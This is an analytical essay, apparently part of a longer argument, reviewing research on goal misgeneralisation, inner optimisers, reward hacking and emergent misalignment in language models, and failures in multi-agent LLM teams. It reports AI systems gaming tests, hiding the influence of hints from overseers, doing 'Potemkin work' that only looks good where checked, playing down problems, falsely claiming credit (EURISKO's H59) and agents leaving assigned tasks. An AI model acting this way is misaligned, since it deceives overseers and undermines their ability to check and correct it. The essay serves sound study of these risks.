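Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size *η* gives *w* = *η*∑*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. The prediction for a new number *x* is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

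Attention layers are the parts of a transformer that relate each item in a text to earlier ones, and a simplified attention layer can calculate the same thing. It multiplies the new number by each earlier *x*ᵢ and weights the matching answer *y*ᵢ by the result. In the example, the sum of *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ is 10, so a step size of 0.2 gives *w* = 2 and the layer predicts 6. The 2022 paper reports that trained transformers learn a construction of this kind.

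Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues extended the idea to predicting the next item in a sequence in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They hypothesised that the transformer builds a small temporary model of the sequence and improves it as more of the sequence arrives, and called this process mesa-optimisation. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) later proved that a transformer does learn to take one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the training data, but that in general a trained transformer will not perform ordinary gradient descent on this problem.

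This case has the clearest inner objective, which is to reduce the error on the examples, but the evidence comes from comparing trained networks with a known construction rather than from steering a plan. It is also the least worrying case. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that fitting a line to numbers isn't agentic behaviour. If this process counts as an optimiser, a capable system can contain optimisers that need no supervision, because their objectives concern only the prompt and the system does its job by reducing the error.

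### Competence with the wrong goal

An inner optimiser with the wrong goal is a serious problem only if it stays competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to show experimentally that a trained agent can keep its skills while pursuing something other than its reward.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward, worth 10 points. During training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent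 that could not see it, so it may not have been entirely indifferent.

The agent did much better when as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent look for it anywhere in new ones. Both remedies depended on knowing which two goals to separate, and developers of a more complex system may not know that.

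Langosco and colleagues also needed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared how well two kinds of explanation fitted an agent's movements, one in which it was pursuing some goal and one in which it was following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, one simulated agent always went to where the goal had been during training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another agent had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a new place. The method gave a probability of about 0.07 that this agent was goal-directed.

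So an AI can be capable without having the intended goal, at least in simple games. *Doom doubts* does not claim otherwise, but the CoinRun result undermines any version of the control requirement that defines control in terms of the designers' goal and capability as general skill.

### What language models learn from narrow training

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. The models were trained on multiple-choice questions for which the right answer was always A. They could earn full marks by working out the answer or by choosing A, and they learned to go by position. This also affected their behaviour on data they had never trained on. The result is weaker evidence than CoinRun that competence survives a change of goal, because choosing A takes no skill, while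 the CoinRun agent still had to avoid every obstacle.

The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young that bears on whether an overseer would notice. Young gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints on two sets of exam questions. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its written reasoning acknowledged the hint but its final answer did not. In only 0.5%, the answer acknowledged the hint but the reasoning did not. An overseer who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of those cases.

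Further training on a narrow set of data can also make a language model broadly misaligned, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this can happen with data such as harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences or examples of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test. Anthropic's study of November 2025 examined misalignment that arises from reward hacking. This route matters because a flawed test can reward bad behaviour without anyone intending it.

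These cases differ from CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent drew the wrong lesson from it. A test that rewards cheating is itself wrong, so outer alignment has failed before the model generalises. It is also less clear that the model has a new goal. It may have learned a general style of bad conduct, which would worsen its behaviour without giving it anything to plan towards.

### Malign generalisation

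The CoinRun results do not depend on finding an optimiser inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that a model can pursue the wrong goal without mesa-optimisation.

The LessWrong post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* had already argued that researchers should describe the problem without assuming an inner search. It points out that even humans may not be mesa-optimisers by the strict definition, because presumably no part of the brain holds an explicit objective that the rest tries to maximise. It proposes the term "malign generalisation" for cases where a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not.

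Its example is a small network in a maze with keys and chests. The network earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and it learns to head for the nearest key. It runs no explicit search, yet in a maze with far more keys than chests it acts as though its goal were to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues later built a version of this maze. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

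*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for the same fault by counting the keys each agent carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. The results suggested that the failing agents were still competent enough to pursue the wrong goal.

Commenters on the post largely accepted the broader term but disagreed about how much search matters. One tentatively expected that the most worrying models do search internally, at least as much as people do. If so, researchers might be able to separate such a model into pieces and inspect its objective. Others preferred to focus on systems whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, whether or not anyone can find that goal inside them.

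The Leela result partly supports the commenter, since the network looks ahead even though nobody designed it to. But the key collector shows why the control requirement, even if true, doesn't ensure that an AI pursues the right goal. A network with no sub-optimisers cannot violate the requirement, but it can still competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Parts that pull in different directions

Most of these experiments test whether a capable system must have the intended goal more directly than they test whether it must control its parts. The CoinRun agent, for example, has no internal overseer that sets goals for other parts and corrects them. Two studies come closer to testing control, because they found parts of one system working against each other or independently.

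Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to the Leela network and decoded the preferred move at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move appeared at a middle layer but the final output was a different move, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules. Look-ahead worked normally in these "forgotten" puzzles, but later layers overrode it, usually in favour of a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this bias towards safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

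The network even had the information needed to detect the mistake. Besides choosing moves, it estimates who is winning, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated its position higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Nothing in the network used this estimate to correct the choice.

Defenders of the control requirement can point out that the network failed thousands of puzzles because of this lack of coordination. Yet it still plays very strong chess. The late layers do far more good than harm, since in a tournament the full network rated about 600 points higher than a version that stopped one layer earlier. The conflict is between a calculation and a habit, both produced by the same training, so it shows that a capable system can tolerate poor coordination but not that it can tolerate a part with a rival goal.

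The other case comes from CoinRun. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor seeking what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

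The two components had therefore come to favour different things, yet the agent still moved through the levels skilfully. But the critic guides the actor only during training. After that, the actor chooses every move and the critic cannot stop it. The experiment therefore does not show how well a system with an active supervisor, such as a team of agents, would work if the supervisor and its helpers had different goals.

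## What misdirected sub-agents cost the systems that use them

If losing control of its parts limits a system's capability, the system should perform measurably worse when those parts pursue their own aims. The question is older than language models, because several early AI programs consisted of many small parts that competed for influence.

### Credit without work

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO looked for new ideas in fields such as number theory, war games and chip design. It applied heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". It also created new heuristics and judged them by their results. Each idea and heuristic had a score called its Worth. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of an energy gun in a war game, whose Worth started at 500 and eventually fell to 100.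 Another entry, My Creator, recorded which heuristic had produced each new idea.

Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth. At first nobody could see why. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. According to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, this false credit would have made the program use the heuristic more often.

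The program favoured heuristics with high scores, and H59 happened to raise its own score. H59 had no goal and didn't search for anything, so a part can exploit the system around it without being an optimiser.

EURISKO coped much better with a heuristic that was merely bad. To generalise a useful heuristic, it had changed "and" to "or" in the conditions for considering it. The new version came up for consideration much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. The program detected this, deleted the new version, and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It didn't catch H59, because it judged heuristics by the same records that H59 was falsifying. Heuristics also had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the program could not change it.

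Lenat doesn't quantify the damage H59 did. It was probably limited, since he reports that EURISKO found valuable ideas in both fleet design and chip design. But people found the fault, and without them the program might have given more and more of its time to a heuristic that contributed nothing.

### Paying for influence

John Holland's classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s onwards, are collections of if-then rules that read and post short messages. When several rules match the current messages, they bid for the right to act, each offering a share of its "strength", a number that works rather like money. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages made it eligible, and it collects any reward that its own action earns. Holland called this the bucket brigade, because payments pass backwards along the chain of rules.

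Suppose one rule finds the laboratory's measurements and a second rule analyses them, earning a reward of 10. If the first rule bid 3 for its turn and the second bid 6, the second gains 4 after paying its 6 to the first, and the first gains 3. A rule that does useful early work can therefore become strong even though it never receives the final reward directly.

A trick like H59's is harder in such a system because a rule has to pay before it can act. But several rules can act at once, and a useless rule that acts alongside a useful one may share the payment, so the system may strengthen both.

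Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to close gaps of this kind. He thought self-interested agents would cooperate only if the system enforced property rights and conserved money. One agent at a time owns the right to work on the problem. Agents bid for that right in an auction, and the winner pays the current owner. The new owner makes a change, then sells the right to the next bidder or collects the reward if the problem is solved. Agents cannot create money, so one that keeps losing it goes broke and is removed.

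An agent might buy a half-solved problem for 5. If it makes progress and the next agent pays 8, it gains 3. If it makes the problem worse and the next agent pays only 2, it loses 3. As long as bids reflect how close the problem is to a solution, an agent can profit only by adding value and cannot take credit for other agents' work.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that such an economy learned to solve almost all of a set of random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods handled stacks of at most 8 blocks. The result shows that a system can perform well when every part pursues only its own income, provided the rules make income depend on useful work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money rules, because those methods differed in other ways too.

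The research manager could similarly try rewarding its coder only when a later experiment confirms the analysis. The coder would still not share the manager's goal, but it would gain less from getting faulty programs past the checker. This works only if somebody can eventually tell whether the analysis was right. That is easy in a block-stacking problem, because the computer can check the order of the blocks.

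### Demons in imperfect search

A runaway part can also stop a system from improving at all. In 2020 John Wentworth used the name "demons" for patterns that persist by exploiting weaknesses in a search process. A LessWrong contributor called DaemonicSigil then built a toy model of the idea in a post titled *Tessellating Hills*. The model uses gradient descent, with a little random noise, to minimise

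$$L(x) = -x_0 + \varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\, s_j(x).$$

Real progress means increasing *x*₀. Each *s*ⱼ is a fixed pattern of small hills and valleys that repeats across the landscape, and the size of *x*ⱼ determines how strongly that pattern affects the search. Because *ε* is small, the patterns matter little at first.

Some patterns happen to contain ridges that turn part of the movement along *x*₀ into an increase in *x*ⱼ. This strengthens the pattern, which then diverts more of the movement. In DaemonicSigil's run, *x*₀ rose steadily for a few thousand steps while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew rapidly until it trapped the search in a valley, where progress stopped.

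The model gives the causal claim some support, because the search stopped making progress once it lost control of the patterns. It also shows that a selection process may strengthen the part that ruins it, since gradient descent follows the local slope regardless of where a ridge leads. But DaemonicSigil chose the function to make this possible, so the result is not evidence of how often it happens in real networks. The demon also halts the search without gaining any abilities of its own, so it is not a competent agent.

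### Misunderstanding, incompetence and rival aims

Teams of language-model agents offer more recent evidence, but it is often unclear whether their failures show that an agent had a goal of its own. Suppose the research manager's coder leaves half the pipe measurements out of its analysis. It may have thought the manager wanted only the recent ones, misread the file, or noticed that the checker raises fewer objections to a smaller set of data. The manager gets the same faulty analysis in each case, but only in the last did the coder have a goal of its own, which was to satisfy the checker.

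*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 guide to such risks, similarly distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" because they are unreliable from agents that "fail competently" because they strategically pursue individual goals. Many of the failures it discusses are of the first kind.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of the subject, analysed seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. It identified 14 ways the teams failed and sorted them into faults of system design, "inter-agent misalignment" (a label that is easy to misread) and poor checking. In a later version of the study, with more than 1,600 records of teams at work, these three categories made up about 44%, 32% and 24% of the failures.

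"Inter-agent misalignment" here mostly means that information did not reach the agent that needed it, or that an agent's actions did not match its reasoning. In one example, an agent learned that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with the wrong details. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to make the login fail. Reading the 32% as an estimate of how often sub-agents pursue rival goals would therefore greatly overstate the evidence for the control requirement.

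*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) later counted failures by cause in more detail. It found problems with tools or evidence in 1,430 records, and problems with reasoning or understanding the task in 1,390. Agents made unsupported assumptions or guessed in 764 records. They misread a tool's output in only 14, but in 300 they ignored a relevant result or did not share it with those who needed it.

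Those 300 cases could include neglect, confusion and deliberate omission, which a count of outcomes can't distinguish. Rewording the coder's instructions, as in the test for intent misalignment, could help to tell them apart. An experimenter could also change the checker's tests. If the coder's omissions then change too, the coder is probably trying to pass those tests.

### The price of working together

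Teams of agents can perform badly even when no member has a different goal. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this in 260 configurations across six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every configuration the same tools, prompts and amount of computation, and varied how the agents were organised. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Other teams debated as equals or reported to an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and checks the results. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but its helpers also exchanged messages with each other.

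| Arrangement | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Debate between equals | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. It isn't a ratio of failure rates, so it is weaker evidence against unsupervised agents than it may appear. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that the error factor had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other features of coordination. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations not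 used to fit it.

The kind of task mattered much more than the averages show. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while others looked at the news and the effects on operations. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and teams of independent agents did 70% worse. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned separate agents to the trivial jobs of looking up the recipe and checking its materials, and used up its budget on messages.

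The Minecraft agents wasted effort even though their goals did not conflict. Measuring the harm from a rival goal therefore requires comparing a team that has one with a team that does not, because a comparison with a single agent would also count the ordinary losses from teamwork.

How much a supervisor can recover depends on the share of errors it catches, as in the compounding calculation. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that checking helps, at least with honest mistakes. Teams whose members checked one another's work, or had an orchestrator do it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where structured numbers are easier to verify. An orchestrator was especially good at keeping agents from forgetting information the team had already established.

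On a web-browsing benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that teams with a weak orchestrator and strong helpers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak helpers. This held for models from all three companies they tested. The result gives some support to the view that loose control is enough, but all the helpers were trying to do the task. A weak orchestrator may be adequate for coordinating cooperative helpers but very bad at catching one that is trying to evade its control. The study's models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

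Checking can introduce new errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority gave way to the majority. A majority vote offers little protection after that kind of discussion. In another case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

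Researchers can measure the harm disloyalty does by deliberately putting bad agents into a team. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues studied teams with faulty members that were either "clumsy" or malicious. The researchers found that teams with a hierarchy lost less performance than teams with other structures. The experiment comes closer to testing the causal claim, because the experimenters knew which agents were working against the task. But an agent instructed to introduce errors isn't quite like a coder with its own goal, which causes damage only where that serves its goal and may do excellent work everywhere else.

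In August 2026 METR reported on OpenAI agents that had left their assigned task in July. No larger system was directing those agents, so the incident provides little evidence of how much such departures harm a system that is trying to keep its agents on task.

### Inconsistent errors

An agent with a steady rival goal should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the errors of AI models fit that description. They ran models many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

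$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the coder has to estimate how many years a coating will last, and the right answer is 10. If its estimate is always 13, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If its estimate is 7 half the time and 13 the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

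Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. To check whether this was just because hard tasks take longer, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

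Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, coherence improved with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

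These results suggest that plain unreliability may now harm long projects more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal does. They also help explain why redundancy works. When the researchers averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging would help the coder that alternates between 7 and 13 but not the one that always answers 13. In a long project, the manager often can't average answers, because an agent can't go back and try again after sending an email or deleting a file.

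However, the measure has an important limit as evidence about goals, because it is based on how consistent results are, and an agent with a fixed goal can still produce varied results. If the manager draws the checker's tests at random, a coder that always aims to pass them may write a different faulty program each time, and its errors would count mostly as variance.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with well-defined right answers, and they don't think the training objectives for those tasks were badly specified. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. The coder that aims to satisfy the checker is such a case, since the manager has given it a flawed stand-in for a correct analysis. So the study gives good reason to expect accidents in long tasks, but much less reason to expect that capable sub-agents with flawed instructions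 will fail at random.

### Work that is hard to check

A misdirected sub-agent may also do harm mainly in work that benchmarks don't measure. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AIs motivated mainly to do well in training and evaluation, for example by earning a high reward. Such an AI tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. Redwood Research calls the result "Potemkin work", after the sham villages with impressive fronts.

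Suppose a reviewer can check 70% of a project. One coder does 95% of the checkable work properly but only half of the rest, and another does 90% of everything properly. A manager that relied on the reviewer's scores would choose the first coder, with 95% against 90%. But the first coder does only 81.5% of the whole project properly, so the manager would be choosing the worse coder, because the review covered only the part of the work where that coder was trying.

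Redwood Research expects this to affect some fields much more than others. Capability research is relatively easy to check, since a developer can run an experiment and see whether benchmark scores rise. Research on safety and strategy is harder to check, and an error there may stay hidden until it matters. AIs that aim only to look successful could therefore speed up capability research enormously while contributing little to safety. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative, but bases it on how current models behave, such as writing code to fit particular tests or playing down problems in their work.

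This is awkward for the causal version of the control requirement, which predicts that misdirected sub-agents will hold a system back. They may do so only at tasks where poor performance is hard to detect. Such a system could keep improving at programming, mathematics and AI research, and its developers would have little commercial reason to stop.

A team of such helpers might be easier to manage than expected. An AI that seeks a high reward for its current task has no particular reason to protect other AIs, even copies of itself, and Redwood Research suggests that it would readily report another copy for a reward. The manager could therefore reward its checker for every fault it finds in the coder's work, even if neither the checker nor the coder shared the manager's goal. But the checker would have no reason to look for faults that nobody could later confirm, so the arrangement doesn't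 help with the work that is hardest to check. Redwood Research also warns that these motives may be unstable. One agent could acquire a more ambitious goal during its work and spread it to the others through shared memory, and their failures would then no longer be independent.

Poor results on hard-to-check work don't prove that an AI is aiming to look good. It may never have learned to do such work well, because training gave it little feedback, or it may not be trying very hard. Redwood Research's account suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. An AI that is chasing rewards should respond quickly when it learns that the standard has changed. The manager could therefore tell its coder that an expert will now examine the part of the analysis that nobody used to read. If that part improves at once, the coder had been saving its effort for work that somebody would check.
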